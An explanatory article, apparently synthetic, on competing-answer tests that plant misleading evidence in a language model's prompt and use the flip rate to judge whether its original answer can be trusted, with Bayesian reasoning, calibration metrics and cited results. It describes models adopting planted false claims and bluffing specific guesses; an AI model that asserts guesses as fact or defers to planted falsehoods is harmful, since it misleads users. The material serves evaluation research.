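# Competing-answer tests for hallucination: checking whether a model's answer changes when conflicting alternatives are put in its context

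## What the test does and the terms it needs

A competing-answer test lets a tester estimate, without looking up the answer, whether to trust what a large language model says (a program, such as ChatGPT, trained on a very large body of text to produce more text). The tester asks the model a question, then asks it again several times, each time adding text that supports a different answer. The first answer passes if the model keeps to it, but if the model switches, the tester treats the first answer as less reliable.

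People use such tests to catch hallucinations, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent, grammatical text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. One of their examples is a model naming Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Earlier and weaker language models often produced obvious nonsense when they failed, but modern models' errors read as smoothly as their correct statements. These errors are also specific. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students bluffing in an exam, who write "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

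A reader who has a reference answer, meaning one from a source known to be right, can check the model's answer against it. Without one, people judge the model's answers poorly. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes computer engineering students who caught errors mostly in coding and technical subjects, which they already knew. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people generally thought models were more accurate than they were. A test that needs only the model itself is appealing for this reason.

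### Two sources for one answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the question and any instructions, documents or earlier conversation. Researchers also call it the context, especially when they mean the material around the question. A model draws on this text and on what it learned in training, which it stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this learned knowledge parametric knowledge.

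A prompt can override what a model remembers from training, which is usually useful because facts change. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina were football's world champions. A line in the prompt about Spain winning the 2026 final updates the model's answer. But a false line can override memory in the same way. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest such clash between prompt and memory, called a knowledge conflict, in which a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France. A competing-answer test creates these conflicts on purpose.

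A competing-answer test makes sense only for questions about the world, where the added text has no special authority. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates errors about the world from failures to stay faithful to the prompt, and it counts disregarding the supplied context in favour of the model's own memory as one of those failures. In a task such as summarising a document, keeping an answer that conflicts with the supplied text is therefore a kind of hallucination, but the test would reward it.

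### One run on two questions

The procedure has five steps.

1. Ask the question with nothing added to the prompt. The reply is the original answer.
2. Produce competing answers: different answers to the same question that could not be true together with the original one.
3. Write misleading evidence for each competing answer. This can be a bare claim, a document, or the opinions of other speakers.
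4. Re-ask: put the question again with one piece of misleading evidence in the prompt. Each re-ask starts a fresh conversation, so the model does not see its original answer.
5. Count the flips, which are the re-asks where the model's answer differs in meaning from the original answer, and divide by the number of re-asks. This share is the flip rate.

Suppose a tester tries this on the capital of Australia and on the birth year of Ilse Brandauer, a fictitious minor painter born in 1887. The model's original answers are Canberra and 1892. These answers and all the results below are also fictitious.

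| Question | Competing answer | Misleading evidence | Answer to the re-ask | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | "An expert says that the answer is Sydney." | Canberra | No |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | A travel guide's paragraph on "Sydney, the national capital" | Canberra | No |
| Capital of Australia | Melbourne | "An expert says that the answer is Melbourne." | Canberra, though parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927 | No |
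| Capital of Australia | Melbourne | A travel guide's paragraph on "Melbourne, the national capital" | Canberra | No |
| Brandauer's birth year | 1884 | "An expert says that the answer is 1884." | 1884 | Yes |
| Brandauer's birth year | 1884 | A museum catalogue entry giving 1884 | 1884 | Yes |
| Brandauer's birth year | 1901 | "An expert says that the answer is 1901." | 1892 | No |
| Brandauer's birth year | 1901 | A museum catalogue entry giving 1901 | 1890 | Yes |

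The flip rate is 0 out of 4 for Canberra and 3 out of 4, or 0.75, for 1892. If the tester decided beforehand to flag any answer with a rate of 0.5 or above, Canberra passes and 1892 is flagged for checking. The remark about parliament changes only the wording of the reply, so it does not count as a flip. The last row does count, even though the model did not adopt the year in the catalogue, because the definition requires only that the answer changed.

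Both verdicts happen to be right in this run, but the test can make two kinds of error. A miss is when it passes a wrong answer. This could happen if training had fixed "Sydney" so firmly in the model's weights that it answered Sydney every time, whatever the evidence for Canberra. A false alarm is when the test flags a right answer, as it would have if the model had first answered 1887 and then changed its answer when given the alternatives.

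*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) describes a procedure close to this one and is the source of the "expert" wording in the table. The procedure works mainly on questions with a fixed list of options, so the options the model did not choose serve as the competing answers. It keeps the original answer and lowers the confidence attached to it when the re-asks go badly. This is worth copying because the answers to the re-asks help judge the original answer but should not be treated as corrections; in the Brandauer example, none of them is the true year.

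### Kinds of uncertainty and ways to measure it

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could remove it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language rare in its training data; more text in that language would help. They tie this kind of uncertainty closely to hallucination, since a model that must answer with little knowledge of the subject is more likely to make something up. Jawad and Caragea propose using susceptibility to misleading text as a measurable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. They reason that misleading text should not change an answer based on solid knowledge, though this needs to be tested by experiment.

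Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model knows, because the question has several acceptable answers or a random outcome. For example, if a model is asked to name a city in Australia and answers Perth, then answers Hobart after a sentence about Hobart is added to its context, it is correct both times. Du and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by dropping every question with more than one answer on record. Benjamin Franklin, for instance, was a politician, a scientist and an author, so a second answer about his occupation may not contradict the first. A tester should screen questions in the same way.

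Resampling, also called self-consistency, means asking a model the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree. The answers can vary because models normally choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A simple confidence score is the share of answers that agree, so 12 matching answers out of 15 give 12/15, or 0.8. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, take five samples and compute the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples giving each answer. Five identical answers score 0. With natural logarithms, a four-one split scores about 0.50 and a three-one-one split about 0.95. In one example of disagreement, Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

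Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports when asked, such as "80%". It takes little compute to obtain and is easy to read, but it is often too high. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that it can also be inconsistent. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% that he was born in 1990. These figures cannot both be right, because they add up to 120%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call the underlying tendency suggestibility, meaning that the model assigns more confidence to a claim because the claim is in its prompt.

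Calibration error, usually called expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, the tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, so the gaps are 30 points and 0, and the ECE is 15 points, or 0.15. Before using flip rates in this calculation, the tester has to convert them into probabilities using questions with known answers, because a flip rate of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of error.

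AUROC is the chance that a score rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have flip rates of 0.75 and 0.25, and three right ones have 0, 0 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher flip rate in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, all but 0.25 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score can do well on one of AUROC and ECE and badly on the other. For example, a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall but doesn't help a tester decide which answers to check. Both measures need reference answers, so a tester calculates them on a trial set before using the test where no such answers exist.

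### Pressure instead of repetition

Resampling adds nothing to the prompt. A competing-answer test adds pressure. Jawad and Caragea put the difference in terms of what the model has to withstand: its own randomness in the one case, an outside challenge in the other. (Some methods reword the question between samples. That changes the prompt, but it still gives the model no reason to prefer another answer.)

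The distinction matters most when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the model answered 1892 in five samples out of five. Resampling would give that answer a perfect score. But the model may answer 1892 only because nothing in the prompt conflicts with it, and one line from a catalogue might be enough to change the answer. Checking for this justifies the extra work of writing evidence. The test can also run with the temperature at zero, which removes nearly all the randomness resampling depends on.

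Flips caused by misleading evidence are hard to separate from random variation, since a model that samples at random will sometimes change its answer without any such evidence. If it answers 1892 in three out of five unchanged repeats, then about 40% of re-asks should produce some other year even if the misleading evidence has no effect. A flip rate of 0.5 would then be a weak sign that the evidence had an effect. Flip rates from a model with the temperature above zero should be reported alongside the rate at which its answer changes when the prompt is simply repeated.

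Stated confidence is the model's report of how sure it is of an answer, while the competing-answer test checks whether the model keeps that answer when its context contradicts it. A model may report 95% confidence and still change its answer the first time it is contradicted.

### Three readings of a flip

The test records whether a model changes its answer. A change has at least three possible explanations, so the test alone doesn't show whether the answer is true, which is what people want to know.

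The answer may be false. In that case, the model had no firm knowledge, made a plausible guess, and dropped it when the prompt offered another answer. This is the explanation a tester hopes for, and the 1892 example fits it.

The answer may also be true but weakly held, perhaps because the fact was rare in the training text or because the model worked it out from hints. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that educated guesses can often be right while the model remains uncertain. If the model then changes its answer, the change accurately reflects its uncertainty but wrongly suggests that the original answer was false. Distinguishing a weakly held truth from a false guess requires a reference answer, however many times the question is asked again.

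The remaining possibility is that the model defers to its prompt even on matters it knows well. *HACK* (2025) treats wrong answers as a separate class of hallucination when the prompt causes them even though the model has the right knowledge. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) has a similar category, context-distraction errors, in which the model would answer reliably from the right cue but the context makes a competing cue more probable. How far a model defers also depends on details unrelated to the truth. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift the balance between memory and prompt by tens of percentage points. If such a model changes its answer, the change may reflect the tester's wording more than any problem with the original answer.

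A tester can check for deference, unlike weak knowledge, without having reference answers to every question. One way is to ask again with a control prompt, which replaces the misleading evidence with neutral or supporting text and so shows the effect of added text by itself. Another is to include questions that the model certainly knows. If the model in the example had dropped Canberra as readily as 1892, the tester could have learned almost nothing from its answers about the painter. But it kept Canberra all four times under the same kinds of evidence, so blanket deference probably doesn't explain why it changed the birth year three times. The tester can reasonably conclude that the model was unsure of 1892, but still needs the parish register to find out whether that year was wrong.

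## Why an unsure model follows what it is shown

A competing-answer test assumes that a model is more likely to change its answer to match contrary text when it has little information about the question. Probability theory gives a reason to expect this and also shows when to expect the opposite. In 2024, two research groups built methods on similar reasoning, using models that are now several generations old. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer models only partly behave as the theory predicts.

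### The prior-odds rule

Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner should revise its beliefs when evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives probability p(a) to its original answer a and p(b) to a competing answer b, and then reads a piece of misleading evidence e in favour of b. Its new odds are

p(a | e) / p(b | e) = [p(a) / p(b)] × [p(e | a) / p(e | b)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning how strongly the model preferred a before it saw the evidence. The second compares how likely this text would be to turn up if a were true with how likely it would be if b were true. If the text is ten times likelier under b, the evidence is worth 10 to 1 in favour of b. A model that always gives its most probable answer therefore flips from a to b when

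p(e | b) / p(e | a) > p(a) / p(b),

which means that the evidence favours b by more than the prior odds favour a.

If the context contains evidence that favors answer b over answer a by 10 to 1, its effect depends on how sure the model already was. A model that assigns probability 0.90 to a and 0.05 to b starts with odds of 18 to 1 for a. The evidence cuts these to 1.8 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. A model that assigns 0.50 to a and 0.30 to b starts with odds of about 1.7 to 1 for a. The same evidence turns these into 6 to 1 for b, so the model switches to b, even though both models would have answered a without the evidence. If the evidence also favors b over every other answer by 10 to 1, the probability of a falls to about 0.62 in the first model and 0.14 in the second.

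Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each new piece of evidence adds its own amount to the log odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this form to model how examples in a prompt shift a language model's beliefs, except that the total shift in log odds grows more slowly than the number of examples. For an ideal reasoner, two independent documents worth 10 to 1 each are worth 100 to 1 together, enough to overturn odds of 18 to 1. A language model may give the second document less weight than the first, so adding documents is an unreliable way to strengthen the evidence.

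The rule makes the strength of the evidence a cut-off. Evidence that favors the alternative by 10 to 1 flips every answer with prior odds below 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 would flip nearly every answer, and evidence of 1.1 to 1 almost none. A tester learns little in either case, so the evidence needs to be about as strong as the beliefs the test has to sort.

### How far the model trusts its prompt

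The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how far the model treats its prompt as reliable. For example, suppose a question has two options, and an adviser known to be right 70% of the time disagrees with a reasoner's answer. The advice favours the other option by 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 to 1, so an ideal reasoner should switch only if its confidence in its original answer was below 0.70. In general, the cut-off equals the adviser's accuracy.

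Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran this experiment, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. This other model did not exist. They measured the tested model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often it was correct. The comparison below comes from trials in which the model could not see its first answer, as in a re-ask.

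| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which an ideal reasoner stops flipping | Confidence at which half of Gemma's answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's flips broadly fit the rule. It almost always flipped when its confidence was low, and the flip rate dropped steeply once confidence passed a threshold, which was higher for more accurate advisers. But the thresholds were far higher than the rule implies. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet Gemma treated such advice as favoring the suggested answer by more than 3 to 1. Across all accuracies, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. A flip therefore indicates less doubt in Gemma than it would in an ideal reasoner.

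Models differ so much in the weight they give to evidence in the context that the same flip rate can mean different things for different models. If a museum catalogue shifts one model's odds by a factor of 5 and another's by a factor of 500, the second will flip more often, even when its answers without the catalogue are more accurate. Flip rates are therefore comparable only between answers from the same model under the same kind of evidence.

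The choice of competing answer also matters, because p(b) is in the denominator of the prior odds. An absurd answer has a tiny p(b), so a model needs very strong evidence to adopt it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) saw this in *ClashEval* when they edited the values in reference documents. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation (the reference answer was 30 mg). It adopted 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Across more than 1,200 questions, models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth. They were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they had given their own first answer a high probability, as the rule predicts.

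The rule does not depend on whether a is true. If a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.99, all other answers share at most 0.01, so its prior odds favor the false answer over any other by at least 99 to 1. Evidence that favors another answer by 10 to 1 will not change the model's answer, even if that evidence is correct. A true answer with a probability of 0.50 is as easy to flip as a false answer with the same probability.

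The rule also doesn't explain flips to a third answer. In the Brandauer example, a catalogue entry giving 1901 led the model to answer 1890. Evidence for 1901 that has no bearing on the other years should lower the probabilities of 1892 and 1890 in the same proportion, so 1892 should have stayed ahead of 1890. The flip more likely came from random sampling or from the disturbance that any added text can cause. We can therefore infer less about the prior odds from such a flip than from a switch to the answer that the evidence supports.

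### What a flip adds to the model's own probabilities

If a model were perfectly Bayesian, anyone who knew p(a), p(b) and the strength of the evidence could predict whether its answer would flip on every re-ask. Each result would show only whether the prior odds were above or below some cut-off.

A coarse reading is still useful because many commercial services do not reveal their models' probabilities. Even when they do, the probability a language model assigns to a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a request to talk about digit 5641 of π. A model might give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it does not know the digit, or because it knows the digit but could say many other true things, such as that the digit is odd. The first case is epistemic uncertainty and the second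 is aleatoric, but the probability can be the same in both. One way to tell them apart is to show the model an answer and see how it reacts.

### Peeking at an expert's answer

Johnson and colleagues start from the analogy of a student who cheats by looking at someone else's paper. Looking can greatly improve the student's guess if they don't know the material, but it doesn't help if they do. Similarly, if a model's predictions improve when it is given another answer, the improvement measures the information the model lacked.

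The method changes the training data so that each question comes with two answers, drawn independently from the true range of answers, for example by asking two experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, then the second from the question and the first answer. The first answer is always a genuine expert answer during training, so the model learns to rely on it exactly as much as it helps predict the second.

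*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024), which extends the method from pairs to larger sets of answers, gives an example that shows why the method uses two answers. A model looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans may be ambiguous, so that doctors would disagree about each one. Or every scan may be clear to a doctor, with half showing that a cast is needed and half showing that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases, since half the opinions are yes and half are no. With two opinions per scan, the doctors would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

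Ordinary calibration cannot separate these cases. A forecaster who gives every toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated with fair coins, and equally so with a bag containing equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Second-order calibration also requires the model to estimate correctly how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it cannot tell apart. It should estimate no variation for the fair coins and the maximum possible variation for the mixed bag, where each coin's chance of heads is either 0% or 100%.

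Johnson and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated on pairs of answers is automatically second-order calibrated on single ones. The variance it should report for an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)].

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y from the question alone, and p(y | y, x) is the probability it gives to y after seeing y where the first expert's answer would go. The bracketed term is the gain from peeking. The table shows the calculation for heads on three coins. If a coin has two possible versions, the model considers them equally likely.

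| What the model knows about the coin | p(heads) | p(heads) after seeing heads | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It lands one way 80% of the time, but which way is unknown | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| It always lands the same way, but which way is unknown | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The square root of the variance is the typical distance between the model's estimate and the coin's true probability. For the last coin it is 0.5, since the true probability is either 0 or 1 and the model estimates 0.5. The model's first prediction alone is not enough to distinguish the three rows.

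Dividing the two probabilities instead of subtracting them gives a confidence score, p(y | x) / p(y | y, x). On average, a calibrated pair model gives impossible answers at a rate no higher than one minus this score. The researchers tried it on a small model trained from scratch on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. The model had not learned digit 2506. It gave a probability of about 0.2% to the statement that this digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N, and 2.4% after seeing the same statement as an expert's answer, so its confidence was 0.094. For the statement that the digit is even, its confidence was 0.53. Both scores are close to the right values, because a blind guess is correct one time in ten for the digit and half the time for whether it is even.

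Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the predicted limit. The model was not perfectly calibrated even in this artificial setting, and some confidence scores were above 1, which a calibrated model cannot produce. The method also did well on images that people find hard to label and on a navigation game with a hidden danger. None of these experiments used a general-purpose chat model.

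The guarantee does not carry over to a competing-answer test on a chat model, because it depends on calibration over pairs of independent true answers, and developers do not ordinarily train chat models that way. A chat model learns how much to rely on its prompt from a mixture of web text, some of it false, and later training that rewards following instructions and using supplied documents. It may therefore copy an answer from the prompt for reasons other than ignorance. Suppose a model has learned that a coin is fair but, after reading that the next toss will be heads, gives heads a probability of 0.9. The formula returns 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.20, almost as much as for the coin whose behaviour is completely unknown.

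A tester who looks up the truth and then plants a false answer breaks a condition of Johnson and colleagues' proof. The proof allows the answer in the expert's place to be wrong, since they put the model's own guesses there when they test it. But whoever picks that answer must use no information about the question beyond what the model's own predictions contain. The idea that an expert has no need to peek is still a good reason to try the test, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the error rate.

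### Repeating a prompt with a hint

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried the idea on existing models without special training. Their In-Context Learning Test is based on the guess that a model will copy from its context when it lacks knowledge and ignore the context when a question is open. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many, and seeing one of them is no reason for the model to repeat it.

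They first checked that a language model could learn this behaviour. They made up questions out of bits, each with a one-bit answer. The first bit showed the question's type. If it was 0, they had picked the answer at random once and then fixed it, so that a model could memorise it. If it was 1, the answer was random every time. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on these questions, sometimes with an earlier copy of the same question and its answer in the prompt. Without a copy, the trained model gave the two possible answers roughly equal probability on the example questions. When they added a copy with an answer, the model gave that answer a higher probability on questions of the fixed type, whether the answer was right or wrong, but its probabilities did not shift on the random ones.

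A competing-answer test needs this last detail, because it means false text can reveal a lack of knowledge as well as true text can. But the task was also very favourable. In training, an earlier answer to a fixed question had always been correct, much as in Johnson and colleagues' pairs, and a single bit indicated whether copying would help the model.

The procedure on real text works on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time:

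1. Give the model a passage that breaks off, and collect the tokens it considers most likely to come next.
2. For each of these tokens, build a new prompt containing the passage, the token, a marker for the boundary between two documents, and the passage again.
3. Have the model predict the next token after the second copy, and compute the entropy of its prediction.
4. Take the lowest entropy over all the candidates. A low value means that at least one hint made the model much surer of what comes next, which the researchers read as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

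They describe this as measuring how "suggestible" a model is under each prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin later measured suggestibility using alternatives the model writes itself.

To score the method, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model to determine which of the small model's uncertainty was epistemic. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both were unsure, they counted it as aleatoric. They used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training ended, and kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens.

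On Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 with a 7-billion-parameter small model and 0.61 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline, the small model's entropy without any hint, scored 0.52 to 0.56, but it was bound to be weak because the researchers had deliberately chosen tokens with similar entropy. The comparison shows that the reaction to a hint contains information that entropy lacks, but not that it would beat entropy on ordinary text. Simple classifiers trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity scored 0.93 to 0.94 on a similar task, so the model contained far more information about its own uncertainty than its reaction to hints revealed.

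The result was also sensitive to the form and content of the hint. Removing the document marker lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. The researchers think the marker makes the hint look like information from a separate source, and that without it the second copy reads as a continuation of the same text. Replacing the likely candidates with random tokens lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.61, which suggests that implausible hints make a weaker test.

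The method failed on Pythia, another family of open models, scoring 0.53 to 0.54, no better than the baseline. The Pythia models repeated whatever was in the context regardless of the prompt, which left no difference in their answers to measure. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect the cause was how Pythia's training data marked the boundaries between documents, but they did not establish this.

The target was also the larger model's confidence, so an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting it should not be read as an AUROC for detecting false answers. A large model can be confident and wrong, or unsure of something knowable. One failure the researchers list is an article about a small district in Yemen that breaks off where it would give the population. The population is a definite number, but the larger model was unsure how to continue, so the scoring treated the uncertainty as aleatoric. The hint test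 classified it as epistemic, which was arguably the better answer, and was marked wrong.

### The same idea on newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of either 2024 method on a current chat model. But later experiments test their underlying assumption that a model's resistance to new text reflects how much it knows.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use coin tosses to measure how much weight models give to earlier evidence. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but one more head should move the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. The researchers gave nine open models evidence from earlier tosses, added sixteen new ones, and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses the earlier evidence had counted as. For an ideal reasoner, 64 earlier tosses would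 count as 64. For the models, they counted as between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed every toss, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

A belief's resistance therefore depended heavily on the form of the evidence behind it. Li and colleagues argue that the models hold an answer without the evidence for it, and reread the text to recover how strongly it supports that answer. When the models first reasoned in writing and wrote down the counts, they treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whichever form the evidence took. The experiments did not cover facts learned in training, which leave no text in the prompt to reread. But they give reason to doubt that resistance will track knowledge closely, and to expect different flip rates from a model that reasons before answering.

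*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books. It used page views of the relevant Wikipedia article to estimate how well a model was likely to know each answer. Each model read a plain false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, in one of three settings. In the first, the sentence simply came before the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the false answer, first for the least-viewed third of the subjects and then for the most-viewed third.

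| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 95.3 → 71.7 | 11.8 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 71.0 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 → 97.3 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 → 94.0 | 64.4 → 43.4 | 76.5 → 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 → 72.0 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 55.9 → 27.3 |

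The first column shows a serious problem for the simplest form of the test, which asks the question again in a fresh conversation with one confident sentence and no further instruction. In that setting, four of the five models followed the falsehood almost every time, however famous the subject. In terms of the prior-odds rule, the planted sentence was such strong evidence that the test could not separate answers the models knew from ones they were unsure of. Smaller models can be just as compliant. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that, when three such models answered, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave the correct answer from memory only 4.3% of the time.

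The expected pattern appears in the second column, where every model except Gemini resisted clearly more on famous subjects. However, Kumaran and colleagues found that showing Gemma its earlier answer cut its flip rate under contrary advice from 85.0% to 39.2%, and raised its confidence even when the adviser offered no opinion. An earlier answer is not new evidence, so some of the resistance in this column probably comes from the model's tendency to stick to what it has already written.

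The third column shows a more basic problem for the Bayesian account. One instruction takes Claude from nearly always following the same false sentence to hardly ever following it. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed it every time. The models' knowledge cannot have changed between these prompts, so a flip may mean only that the model took the prompt as a request to report what the text says. Under the instruction to use its own knowledge, resistance again rose with fame in all five models, but the three commercial ones had few flips left to measure (11.8% is four questions out of 34).

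Page views are only a rough proxy for what a model knows, which is itself an imperfect guide to whether its answer is true. Jeripity Venkata also compared initially wrong answers with initially right ones, using a prompt that reminded the model of its original answer. Llama adopted the false sentence in 83.0% of cases where its original answer was wrong and 56.6% of cases where it was right. Using a single flip as the whole score gives an AUROC of about 0.63. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.3% and 98.2%, which gives an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. The gaps for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were too small to distinguish from chance.

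## Producing the competing answers

The prior-odds rule compares the original answer with one particular alternative, so a flip rate depends on which alternatives the tester picks. Poorly chosen alternatives can make a guess look stable or a sound answer look unstable.

### What makes a competing answer usable

A competing answer needs to be plausible, of the same type and precision as the original answer, incompatible with it, and distinct from the other competing answers. For each requirement, the table gives an example that breaks it. The examples concern Ilse Brandauer, the fictitious painter whose birth year the model gave as 1892.

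| Requirement | Competing answer that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1592 | The model keeps 1892, even if that was a guess, because it knows that she painted in the twentieth century. |
| Same type | Salzburg | A city can't answer a question about a year, so the model has nothing to switch to. |
| Same precision | 9 March 1884 | A full date looks better documented than a bare year, so the model may switch because of the extra detail. |
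| Incompatible | The early 1890s | Both answers can be true, so a model that adopts the vaguer one has not contradicted itself. |
| Distinct | 1884 and "sixteen years before 1900" | Two re-asks test the same alternative, and the flip rate counts one weakness twice. |

Experiments on stated confidence show why plausibility and type matter. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a question with an answer already filled in, and let them add only the probability that it was correct. On average, the right answer got 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, which was another model's mistake on the same question. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions got an average confidence of only 0.18. A model can therefore resist an unsuitable competing answer without being able to identify the right one. On trivia questions,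 the standard form of a correct answer also got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, so a tester should write the competing answers in the same style as the original.

Whether two answers are incompatible depends on the question. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with headache drugs. Suppose a tester asks a model 20 times for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and it answers acetaminophen 18 times. Resampling gives that answer a confidence of 0.9. The tester then asks 20 times for a drug to take for a headache. The model is again right 18 times, but it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, so the confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3. The researchers found the same pattern in a benchmark of 12,000 questions. Llama 3.1 70B had an accuracy of 48% on questions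 with one right answer and 62% on questions with six, but its resampling confidence fell from 51% to 36%.

A competing-answer test has the same weakness, so the tester should narrow such a question until only one answer fits, or leave it out.

### Sources of competing answers

Multiple-choice questions come with competing answers, and Jawad and Caragea use the options the model didn't choose. Exam writers usually make the options similar in type and precision, and if the model chose wrongly, the right answer is among the remaining options. The tester only has to remove options such as "none of the above", which don't name an alternative.

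For open questions, the model itself can supply answers to which it assigns lower probability. The simplest way is to resample and keep every answer that differs from the original. This wastes samples on repeats when one answer is much more probable than the rest. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) drew ten answers per question from a small Gemma model, and among answers of two to four tokens, 30–50% repeated an earlier one.

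Beam search avoids exact repeats. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called beams, and extends them in parallel instead of choosing tokens at random. With three beams, the program takes the three most probable first tokens, tries the possible next tokens for each, keeps the three most probable two-token sequences overall, and continues until the answers are complete. The tester gets three different texts and the probability of each. The texts may still mean the same thing, as "1884" and "in 1884" do.

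Many commercial services do not offer beam search, but some report the most likely tokens at each position of an answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin work around this by cutting the original answer off at some point, adding another of the likely tokens for that position, and asking the model for an answer that begins this way. When GPT-4.1 wrongly said that a Tunisian mufti had served for 17 years, this method produced alternatives including "Twenty years", "Two years" and "12 years".

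If the service doesn't return probabilities, the tester can ask the model for a list of candidate answers. This takes a single call, and the model generates each candidate with the earlier ones in its context. Of the four generation methods that Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared, this one produced the fewest duplicates and the clearest contradictions of the original answer.

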